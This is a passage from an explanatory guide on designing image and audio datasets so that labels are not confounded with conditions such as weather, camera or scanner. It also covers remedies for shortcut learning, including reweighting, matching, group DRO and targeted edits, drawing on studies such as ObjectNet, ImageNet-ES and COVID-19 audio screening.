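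Even with a hundred sessions of one class each, the team would need a grouped split, because a model could recognise individual sessions. Recording both classes equally in every session is better, because it makes the correlation between class and every session-wide property exactly zero, even with only two sessions. The randomised EEG recordings used the same principle, with every class in every run.

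### Should a team standardise conditions or vary them?

Holding a condition constant and crossing it with the label both remove the correlation. Holding it constant is cheaper and gives cleaner pictures. It suits a model that will always work under the same conditions, such as one that inspects parts on a production line under a fixed lamp. But if the vehicle team took every picture under cloud, its data would contain no evidence of how the model behaves in sunshine.

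Standardising only some of the conditions can also give false reassurance. The PlantVillage photographers used one camera and plain sheets of grey or black. Noyan distinguishes background bias, which comes from the places where objects usually occur, from capture bias, which comes from the device, the photographer's habits and the light. The plain sheets removed background bias because the images no longer showed where the plants grew. Capture bias remained, and eight pixels were still enough to identify the class about half the time.

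To measure how much light and camera settings matter, Baek, Park and colleagues built ImageNet-ES, a fully crossed collection described in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024). They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 classes on a screen in a dark room and photographed each with the ceiling lamps on and off. They used 64 combinations of light sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture for half of the pictures and 27 for the other half. They also took five shots of each picture in each light with automatic exposure. Every class is equally common under every setting in the resulting 202,000 photographs, so the class cannot be predicted from the lighting or the camera settings.

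They then tested ready-made networks on the half with 27 settings:

| Network | Original pictures | Average of 27 settings | Best setting | Automatic exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 50.2% | 80.1% | 32.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 58.1% | 83.8% | 51.4% |
| DINOv2-g, with 1.1 billion parameters | 94.7% | 79.6% | 94.2% | 84.3% |

The best setting reduced accuracy only a little, so standardising can work well for a team that will also control the camera when the model is in use. The figure slightly overstates how well the setting works, because Baek and colleagues chose it by its accuracy on the same pictures. But standardising the camera settings is not enough if the light can change. With the same manual setting, switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by up to 18.2 percentage points. Automatic exposure reduced this difference to between 2.4 and 4.4 points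 but gave ResNet-50 much lower accuracy overall.

More varied training data improved accuracy on the studio photographs. A ResNet-50 that Baek and colleagues fine-tuned on the original pictures scored 49.6% on the studio photographs. When they replaced half of its training pictures with studio photographs, it scored 55.8%, and its accuracy on the original pictures stayed about the same. Part of this gain may come from using the same screen and camera in training and testing. Altering pictures digitally was a poor substitute. Adding a strong set of alterations to a basic one raised accuracy on artificially damaged pictures from 51.7% to 57.4%, but lowered it on studio photographs from 50.4% to 49.1%.

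Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a picture on a screen also gives off its own light and casts no shadows. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) describes the same group's successor, which has more varied light. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the successor uses printed pictures and six kinds of lighting. This increases the test set from 64,000 photographs to 192,000.

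For robot data, Xing and colleagues recommend varying the most important conditions within every sub-dataset, independently of the task, and keeping the less important ones consistent. This compromise is sensible when varying everything is impractical, but it depends on knowing which conditions are important. Weather is clearly important for the vehicle team, because the finished model will have to work in both sun and cloud. The team could save effort by using a single lens, as long as the finished system will use the same one.

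### ObjectNet

To build ObjectNet, a large test set, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph household objects at home. For each photograph, an app randomly specified one of four rooms, one of three viewpoints and one of 50 orientations. An animated box on the phone showed how to turn the object. The app usually showed no picture of the object, because people might have looked for an object that matched it.

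Photographing every combination once would have required 313 classes × 4 × 3 × 50 = 187,800 photographs. The finished set has 50,000. Drawing the conditions at random leaves out many combinations but prevents a systematic link between the class and the requested room, viewpoint or orientation.

Discarding photographs can bring such a correlation back. The 5,982 participants took 95,824 photographs, and Barbu and colleagues removed about 48% of them. Some people had photographed a screen instead of an object (23%), and others worked at shared premises, where the same background would have appeared repeatedly (20%). The reviewers rejected only clear violations, to avoid keeping just the easy pictures. Orientation is still correlated with class, because some objects are harder to turn than others. People also hold some objects more often than others, and some classes have typical colours. The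 instructions did not randomise the lighting or the phone, and participants chose which of ten suggested objects to photograph.

Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet-trained networks from 2012 to 2018 on the 113 classes that ImageNet and ObjectNet share. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet. They attribute most of the drop to ObjectNet's random conditions, because ResNet-152's accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between orientations and 15 between viewpoints.

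These differences are weaker evidence than they seem. Barbu and colleagues ranked the conditions from best to worst separately for each class and then averaged across classes, which produces a gap even if the conditions have no effect. Each class has about 160 photographs, or 40 per room. If the network had its overall accuracy of 29% in every room, the best and worst rooms for a class would still differ by about 15 points by chance. This chance gap would be smaller for classes that are very easy or very hard, so rooms may have some real effect, but it could be small.

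The drop could have other causes too. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, speculates that ObjectNet's scenes contain more objects on average than ImageNet's. If so, a network that named the cup beside the labelled plate would be marked wrong for a reason unrelated to the room or the viewpoint.

Barbu and colleagues also retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on a few ObjectNet photographs. Using eight per class raised accuracy on the shared classes by 10 points, from 29% to 39%, compared with an average gain of about 37 points in a survey of 11 other datasets. They conclude that ObjectNet contains fewer regularities that a network can quickly exploit. That is plausible, but the gain would also be small if the photographs were difficult for other reasons.

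Recent models no longer score low on ObjectNet. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 84.4% for SigLIP 2 and 80.5% for its own model, neither of which was trained on ObjectNet's labels. The same models score 83.1% and 82.3% on ImageNet, so the large gap between the two tests has gone, though their lists of classes differ. Models can therefore do well on a randomised test without randomised training data, but they might still learn a strong correlation from a small dataset later used to fine-tune them.

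### Crossing without recording every combination

Full crossing quickly requires a large number of pictures, because each added factor multiplies the number of combinations. *What can we learn about CNNs from a large scale controlled object dataset?* (2015) describes toys photographed on a turntable with 11 cameras, 8 rotations, 5 kinds of lighting and 3 focus settings. That makes 1,320 pictures of each toy on each background, and more than 20 million in total. Collecting that many is feasible with a machine but not for a team that has to drive vans around.

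A fractional plan records only some of the combinations. Suppose the vehicle team wants to vary the weather, the camera and the time of day, with two values each. There are eight combinations, but four are enough to balance every pair of conditions:

| Weather | Camera | Time | Vehicle | No vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | A | Morning | 125 | 125 |
| Sunny | B | Afternoon | 125 | 125 |
| Cloudy | A | Afternoon | 125 | 125 |
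| Cloudy | B | Morning | 125 | 125 |

Each camera takes equal numbers of pictures in and out of sun, and equal numbers in the morning and at other times. Half the sunny pictures are from the morning. Both labels are equally common in every combination of conditions collected, so these conditions can't be used to predict the label, alone or together. Such a plan needs only some of the possible combinations, and the fraction needed shrinks as conditions are added. Seven two-valued conditions have 128 combinations, but a plan with eight of them can balance every pair of conditions, so that each pairing of their values is equally common.

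The drawback is that the team never photographs a sunny afternoon with camera A, so it would not notice if the model failed in those conditions. The team also cannot separate the effect of time of day from the effect of particular pairings of weather and camera.

The team can leave out some combinations of conditions, but it must collect every label under each combination it keeps. The earlier example with two cameras and two shifts was also a balanced fraction, containing four of the eight combinations of camera, shift and label. But each pairing of camera and shift had only one label, so a model could predict the label from the camera and shift together.

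*Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) studies whether robots that learn from demonstrations can handle combinations of conditions missing from their training data. With *n* conditions of *m* values each, there are *m*ⁿ combinations, but showing each value at least once takes only about *m* × *n* changes to the scene. The paper compares several plans for doing this. The "L" plan starts from a standard scene, changes one condition, and restores it before changing another. The "Stair" plan also changes one condition at a time but keeps the earlier changes, so it covers more varied combinations. The "Diagonal" plan changes every condition at once.

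The simulations first varied two conditions with ten values each. With any of these plans, about 20 changes gave results close to those from covering all 100 combinations. With five conditions, only Stair did substantially better than choosing combinations at random.

They then taught a real robot arm to put a fork in a container. They varied five factors, with four values each: the type of fork, its position, the container, the table height and the table surface. This gives 1,024 combinations. L and Stair each used 16 of them, with ten demonstrations per combination. A comparison dataset also had 160 demonstrations, all of the standard scene. They also trained some policies on BridgeData V2, an existing collection of robot recordings.

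| Training data | New pairings in the same kitchen | Trials in two new kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Stair, with BridgeData | Not tested | 31 of 40 |
| L, with BridgeData | 59 of 90 | 24 of 40 |
| Standard scene only, with BridgeData | 22 of 90 | 1 of 40 |
| L alone | 28 of 90 | 11 of 40 |
| Stair alone | Not tested | 0 of 40 |

Every row used the same number of demonstrations, so the large difference between the varied plans and the standard scene is good evidence for varying conditions. But this evidence comes from one robot and one main task, and the varied plans worked much less well without the earlier recordings. Success also depended on which conditions were paired. The robot succeeded on 8 of 9 new pairings of fork type and table surface, but only 2 of 9 pairings of fork position and table height, which both affect how it has to grasp the fork. A team with a limited budget should therefore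 spend it on combinations of conditions that are likely to interact.

Gao and colleagues also tested the policies with unfamiliar objects on the counter, a condition that none of the plans had varied. Without BridgeData, the policies from L and Stair each succeeded in 9 of 15 trials, while the policy from the standard scene succeeded in all 15. They suggest that the varied plans may have introduced spurious correlations. With BridgeData, every policy succeeded in all 15 trials.

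These plans suit the robot because its task stays the same while the scene changes. A classifier's label cannot be one of the conditions in such a plan. Using Diagonal for label and weather would give vehicles only in sun and empty scenes only under cloud, so label and weather would be fully confounded. L might give vehicles in both kinds of weather but empty scenes only in sun, so every cloudy picture would contain a vehicle. The vehicle team could still use L or Stair to choose its combinations of weather, camera and time, as long as it took equal numbers of pictures with and without vehicles in each combination.

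### While the data are coming in

Photographers may depart from the plan if they find it easier to take all the vehicle pictures before lunch. The team should give them a printed list of shots in random order and check the timestamps in the image files to confirm that they followed it.

The operator should also make as many choices as possible without knowing the label, which is called blinding. A photographer will notice a van, but can choose the framing, lens, focus and exposure before opening a sealed card that determines whether the van drives into view. Under this rule, the ranger who used a long lens whenever she suspected a vehicle could not have created her correlation. Whoever deletes bad pictures afterward should follow a written standard and record the label and conditions of every deleted picture, so the team can check whether deletions are more common in some cells than in others.

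Logs should record what happened as well as what the plan required. Baek and colleagues kept a detailed log for every image. ObjectNet's orientation labels record what the app requested, and Barbu and colleagues warn that the actual orientations are less evenly distributed. The vehicle team should not log a day as sunny if it clouded over at noon.

Finally, the team should run a cue-free baseline, such as the earlier test on strips of sky, while it can still change its methods. Noyan tested PlantVillage seven years after its publication, when nobody could photograph the same leaves again. After two days, the team would have 200 photographs and could test on all of them by holding out a different fifth each time. If the sky is unrelated to the label, the score should usually fall between about 43% and 57%. A score of 70% would be a clear warning, with eight days left to find the cause. A score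 near 50% would not rule out a weak association.

### When the team cannot choose

Hospitals cannot assign patients to scanners at random if some patients are too ill to leave their beds. They may be able to do so where two scanners in one department serve the same purpose. Otherwise, a team can block without assigning patients, by including one patient without a fracture for each patient with one, matched on scanner, department and week. The scanner then no longer predicts the label. Blocking protects less well than randomising, because the two groups may still differ in ways that nobody recorded. It also requires patients with and without fractures on every scanner.

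Some combinations of label and setting cannot be collected because they do not exist. Suppose all 100 examples of a rare leaf disease come from one farm and 900 healthy leaves come from nine others. A model could then identify every diseased leaf in the dataset by recognising the farm. The team can replace 100 of the healthy leaves with healthy leaves from the affected farm, so that half of that farm's leaves are healthy and recognising the farm is no longer enough to diagnose the disease. But the dataset still has no diseased leaves from the other farms, so a model could learn that leaves from those farms are always healthy and then miss the first outbreak there.

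## What can be done when the data cannot be collected again?

If a dataset is fully confounded, no training method can reliably correct for it without outside information. Suppose the vehicle team has only 500 photographs of vehicles under sunny skies and 500 of empty scenes under cloudy skies, and every vehicle is easy to see. The brightness rule and the vehicle rule then both classify all 1,000 photographs correctly, so they score equally on any subset of the photographs and under any weighting. Training might produce the vehicle rule, but the team could not tell from its data. The team needs either new examples or knowledge from elsewhere, such as the fact that changing the sky does not remove a vehicle.

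Minority cells supply some of the missing evidence, since 25 photographs of vehicles in cloudy weather show that "vehicle" does not simply mean "sunny". But someone still has to know which association will change. In the original photographs, brightness gives the right answer 95% of the time and the vehicle cue 90%, so these figures give no reason to distrust the weather. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) states the limit generally: two causal models can produce identical training data but differ in which feature will stay reliable.

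### Reweighting and subsampling

If somebody recorded the weather, the simplest remedy is to weight the photographs so that the four cells count equally. The large cells have 475 photographs each and the small ones 25, so each photograph from a small cell gets a weight of 475 / 25 = 19 and every other photograph a weight of 1. Brightness then predicts the correct label for exactly half of the weighted data, so a model gains nothing by using it.

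The cost is a loss of precision. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average as precise as the weighted one, assuming that all the examples are equally noisy:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

= (950 × 1 + 50 × 19)² / (950 × 1² + 50 × 19²)

= 1,900² / 19,000 = 190

With reweighting, the team's 1,000 photographs give only the precision of 190. The team could instead subsample, keeping the 25 photographs in each minority cell and a random 25 from each of the other cells, for a total of 100. Reweighting makes more use of the photographs of vehicles in sunny weather, but with either method the model has only 25 photographs of vehicles in cloudy weather to learn from.

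Large weights also magnify labelling mistakes. If 1% of the labels were wrong, about five sunny scenes with vehicles would be labelled "no vehicle" and join the 25 sunny scenes that really are empty. About a sixth of the scenes in that cell would be mislabelled, and each mistake would count 19 times.

Weighting the rare examples more heavily can also fail because a large network can memorise them. Once their losses are close to zero, multiplying those losses by 19 makes little difference. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports that weighting the rare examples more heavily, or repeating them, can make accuracy in the worst cell collapse during training. It also finds that balancing only the labels, a common substitute when nobody has recorded the condition, consistently works less well than balancing the cells. Balancing the labels would change nothing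 for the vehicle photographs, because there are already 500 of each label.

Balancing does not help on every dataset. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on 40% of the examples in each of ten datasets, chosen either at random or to be as evenly balanced as the smallest cells allowed. Balancing raised accuracy in the worst cell on seven datasets, for example from 58.2% to 83.3% on Waterbirds, and lowered it by 2.9 to 5.4 percentage points on the other three.

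They also tested what happens when developers choose examples by difficulty, as people often do to save computing time. They measured the association by dividing a condition's share within a label by its share overall, which gave 1.9 for sunny vehicles in the first section. A fully confounded dataset would have a ratio of 2. On one version of UrbanCars, a set of car pictures with misleading surroundings, the ratio was 1.92 for a random tenth of the data, 1.54 for the tenth that was hardest for a model, and 2.0 for the easiest tenth. Keeping only clear, typical examples can therefore remove nearly all the exceptions to the association.

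Training on only the hardest examples does not reliably fix shortcut learning. Keeping the hardest 40% of the data raised worst-cell accuracy on Waterbirds to 74.6%, but on a set of celebrity faces it gave only 38.3%, compared with 58.9% for a random subset. In very small subsets with the same number of examples from each cell, choosing the hardest examples worked no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse. Dharmasiri and colleagues point out that hard examples include mislabelled and very unusual ones.

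### Matching and the sound of COVID-19

Matching means pairing each example of one label with an example of the other recorded under the same conditions. If the vehicle team matched on weather alone, it would get 25 pairs in sun and 25 under cloud, or 100 photographs, the same number as with subsampling. Matching is more useful when several conditions matter at once, as they did for the hip X-rays.

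In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) found 93 papers reporting that COVID-19 could be detected from recorded sounds, 44 of them with scores above 0.90. Their own study, part of the UK government's pandemic response, used recordings from 67,842 people who had taken a PCR test, 23,514 of whom tested positive. Each participant read a sentence aloud, breathed out sharply three times, coughed once, and then coughed three times in a row.

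Many of the participants came from the national testing service, where most people had taken a test because they had symptoms. Infection and symptoms therefore both affected who took part, which is the same kind of selection as in the photo editor example. The correlation between infection and symptoms was 0.66 under this recruitment, compared with 0.15 in a random sample of a population with 2% infected.

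On a random split, the best network had an AUC of 0.846 using the spoken sentence, which gave better results than the coughs. The researchers also built a matched test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, with equal numbers of each in every combination of recruitment route, ten-year age band, gender and six measures of symptoms. The same type of network had an AUC of 0.619 on this set.

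Matching the training data did little to improve performance. A network trained on 2,599 infected people and an equal number of matched uninfected people scored 0.635 on the matched test. On a second matched test, made up of people who joined later, it scored 0.604, while a network trained without matching scored 0.621. Either the matched training set was too small, or the sound contained little to learn beyond the shortcut.

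A sore throat is real evidence of COVID-19, so the higher score was not wholly an artefact. But people can report a sore throat without making a recording. In a simulated general population, a model given symptoms and basic personal details had an AUC of 0.757, and a model given only the recordings had 0.733. Combining the two gave 0.787, so the recordings added only 0.03 to what symptoms and personal details achieved alone.

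Coppock and colleagues suspect that even part of the 0.619 comes from unmeasured conditions, such as the room, although their tests of this were inconclusive. Matching balances only recorded conditions, and it leaves out much of the data. The matched training set had 5,198 people from a collection of 67,842, and they therefore recommend planning recruitment so that more participants can be matched.

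### What each training method must be told

Other remedies change how a model trains. They need different information:

| Method | What it does | What the team must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | Reduces the loss in the worst cell | The cell of every training example |
| Last-layer retraining | Refits the final step on balanced data | The cell of each example in a small balanced set |
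| Adversarial removal | Removes the condition from the network's internal features | The condition of every training example |
| Targeted augmentation | Edits the condition in the input | An edit that leaves the object unchanged |

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss in the worst cell instead of the average loss. Suppose a model gives 95% probability to whichever label the weather suggests. Its logistic loss is 0.05 (−ln 0.95) on a typical photograph and 3.00 (−ln 0.05) on an exception, with an average of 0.20. A model that gives every photograph 50% has a loss of 0.69 in every cell. The first model is better under ordinary training because its average loss is lower, but the second is better under group DRO because its worst-cell loss is 0.69 rather than 3.00. Reducing that loss further requires a rule that works in all four cells. Like reweighting, group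 DRO loses its effect if the network memorises the exceptions.

Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting, keeps the trained network and refits only the final layer on a balanced set, such as the 100 subsampled photographs. A small set can be enough because there are relatively few weights to fit. But the method can only use what the earlier layers already detect. Alavi compared retraining a whole network on edited pictures with retraining only its last layer. With a network pretrained on ImageNet, worst-cell accuracy on a version of Waterbirds was 98.2% for the whole network and 95.7% for the last layer. With a network trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs, using pictures with four artificial shortcuts, it was 71.3% for the whole network but 19.0% for the last layer, apparently because the original network had never learned to represent the animals.

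Adversarial removal trains a second classifier to predict the weather from the network's internal features. It reverses the sign of that classifier's training signal before passing it back into the network, so the network learns to make the weather harder to recognise while still predicting the label. These two aims conflict when the weather and the label are strongly associated. In the original photographs, features that identified every vehicle correctly would also reveal the weather 95% of the time. Balancing the cells first removes this conflict.

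Targeted augmentation edits the confounded condition in existing examples, for example by replacing the sky in each photograph with a random one. It can work on a fully confounded dataset because the edits create the missing combinations, whereas the other three methods need examples from the minority cells. However, the edit has to change every trace of the condition, and a new sky would leave the original sunlight and shadows on the van.

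### Do these methods beat simple rebalancing?

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, the source of the earlier X-ray results, compared rebalancing with more elaborate methods. Feature disentanglement splits a network's features into one part for the diagnosis and one for the confounding condition, then penalises statistical dependence between them. Müller and Berens measured that dependence in several ways, including distance correlation and mutual information.

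They used three tasks: telling the digits 0–4 from 5–9 when stroke thickness was misleading, finding fluid around the lungs when sex was misleading, and finding deposits in retinal scans when an artificial filter was. In training, 95% of the images followed the pattern, the same share as in the vehicle photographs. One test set had no association, and in another 95% of the images broke the pattern. These are the AUCs on the inverted test:

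| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial removal | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Adversarial removal and rebalancing | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

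Rebalancing here meant repeating images from the rare combinations. On the digits and X-rays, rebalancing alone produced almost all of the improvement. There was a clear reason to add another method only on the retinal scans, where the results of rebalancing varied a good deal between the five training runs (a standard deviation of 0.09). Rebalancing always scored within 0.03 of the best method on the balanced test.

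The mutual information method did well without rebalancing, but it took 52 minutes to train on the X-rays, compared with 2 minutes for rebalancing and 3 for distance correlation with rebalancing. Adding distance correlation to rebalancing also removed more information about the patient's sex, which a simple classifier could then recover from the diagnostic features 54% of the time instead of 67%. The diagnoses did not improve, which fits the earlier finding that the information a network encodes does not reliably show what it uses.

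All of these methods had an advantage in the benchmark because the researchers knew the misleading condition and had a record of it for every image. The methods also helped less when the association was weaker. On the digits, none of them improved much on ordinary training until more than 85% of the images followed the pattern.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested methods under harder conditions, with little data and very few exceptions in either the training set or the validation set, which developers use to choose a method's settings. It concludes that methods based on explanations of a model's answers generally beat group DRO and last-layer retraining. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It makes small changes to an image until the model's answer flips, then adds the altered images to the training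 data.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this ranking. Sidney Bender, one of the study's two authors, appears to have led the development of the winning method. The study also applied group DRO to models that had already learned the shortcut, although developers normally use it from the start of training.

Its finding about validation sets applies more widely. With so few exceptions, it was hard to choose settings reliably. If the vehicle team kept 5 of its 25 cloudy vehicles for validation, a single photograph would change the measured accuracy by 20 percentage points.

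### When removing one shortcut exposes another

A dataset can contain several shortcuts, and fixing one can make some errors more common. Zhiheng Li and colleagues named this the "Whac-a-Mole" effect in 2023. Alavi explains it with the sum of log-odds used earlier, assuming that the cues' errors are independent given the label.

Suppose the camera also points to the right label in 85% of the vehicle photographs, which gives it log-odds of 1.73. The vehicle cue has 2.20 and brightness 2.94. Now take a cloudy vehicle that the model can see and that the usual camera photographed:

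vehicle + camera − brightness = 2.20 + 1.73 − 2.94 = 0.99

The sum is positive, so the model correctly answers "vehicle". If the team removes the camera shortcut, the sum falls to about −0.75 and the model misses the vehicle. The model relies on brightness as much as before, but it has lost the camera clue, which happened to point to the right answer.

In the worst case, when both the weather and the camera are misleading, the sum still improves from about −2.5 to −0.75. Removing brightness first would have been better. The vehicle cue alone outweighs the camera, so the team would then be right about every photograph in which the vehicle cue was right.

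Alavi found the same pattern in photographs of birds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark:

| Shortcut removed | Only the background misleads | Only the watermark misleads | Worst cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | Not listed | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | Not listed | 85.8% |
| Both | Not listed | Not listed | 98.2% |

Removing either shortcut made the model worse on examples where only the other shortcut pointed to the wrong answer, even though performance in the worst cell improved each time. A team that tracks only the worst cell would miss these losses.

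How well edits work depends heavily on their quality. These are worst-cell accuracies from the same paper:

| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1% | 20.0% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 80.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.2% | 86.9% |
| Exact edits | 94.0% | 94.1% |
| Edits by generative software | 80.0% | 72.0% |

The exact edits were possible because people had assembled these pictures from separate objects and backgrounds. With ordinary photographs, a team would have to use generative software, and only 14% to 43% of the software's accepted edits changed the background to the other kind. Edits that alter the object are worse. In the bird experiment, with only the background shortcut removed, pasting the wrong kind of bird into 5% of the edited pictures lowered worst-cell accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%.

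The arithmetic of the Whac-a-Mole effect is easy to check, but the experiments need independent replication. Alavi is the paper's only author and discloses that AI tools helped develop the theory, write the code and run the experiments.

### What fifty more photographs would buy

"Cannot be collected again" often means that nobody can repeat the whole collection. A few additions may still be possible, and they can be worth far more than their number suggests. If the vehicle team added 25 photographs to each minority cell, those cells would need a weight of only 475 / 50 = 9.5, and the effective sample size would be:

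(950 + 100 × 9.5)² / (950 + 100 × 9.5²) ≈ 362

| What the team adds | New photographs | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 190 |
| 25 in each minority cell | 50 | 362 |
| The whole collection again, on the old schedule | 1,000 | 380 |
| 100 in each minority cell | 200 | 792 |

Adding fifty well-chosen photographs helps almost as much as adding another thousand taken in the old way. The gain is larger for a fully confounded collection, which cannot be reweighted without photographs in its empty cells. With 25 in each empty cell, the effective sample size is again about 190.

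The training methods take comparatively little computing, but they require manual work. For group DRO or adversarial removal, somebody must record the weather in all 1,000 photographs. Last-layer retraining needs fewer records, but the team still has to search the collection for the exceptions, then divide those few between training, choosing settings and testing. Taking two dozen pictures of vans on a cloudy afternoon may be less work, and some of them can go into a test set, which no training method can replace.

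The added pictures need a crossed design too. If they all came from a new phone, a model could learn that cloudy pictures from that phone contain vehicles. The team should therefore use the phone for some pictures in all four combinations: cloudy or not, with or without vehicles.

Sometimes even this is impossible, as with a leaf disease that has appeared on only one farm. The team can then edit its images or add examples from another collection, but it should tell users which combinations of label and condition nobody has tested.
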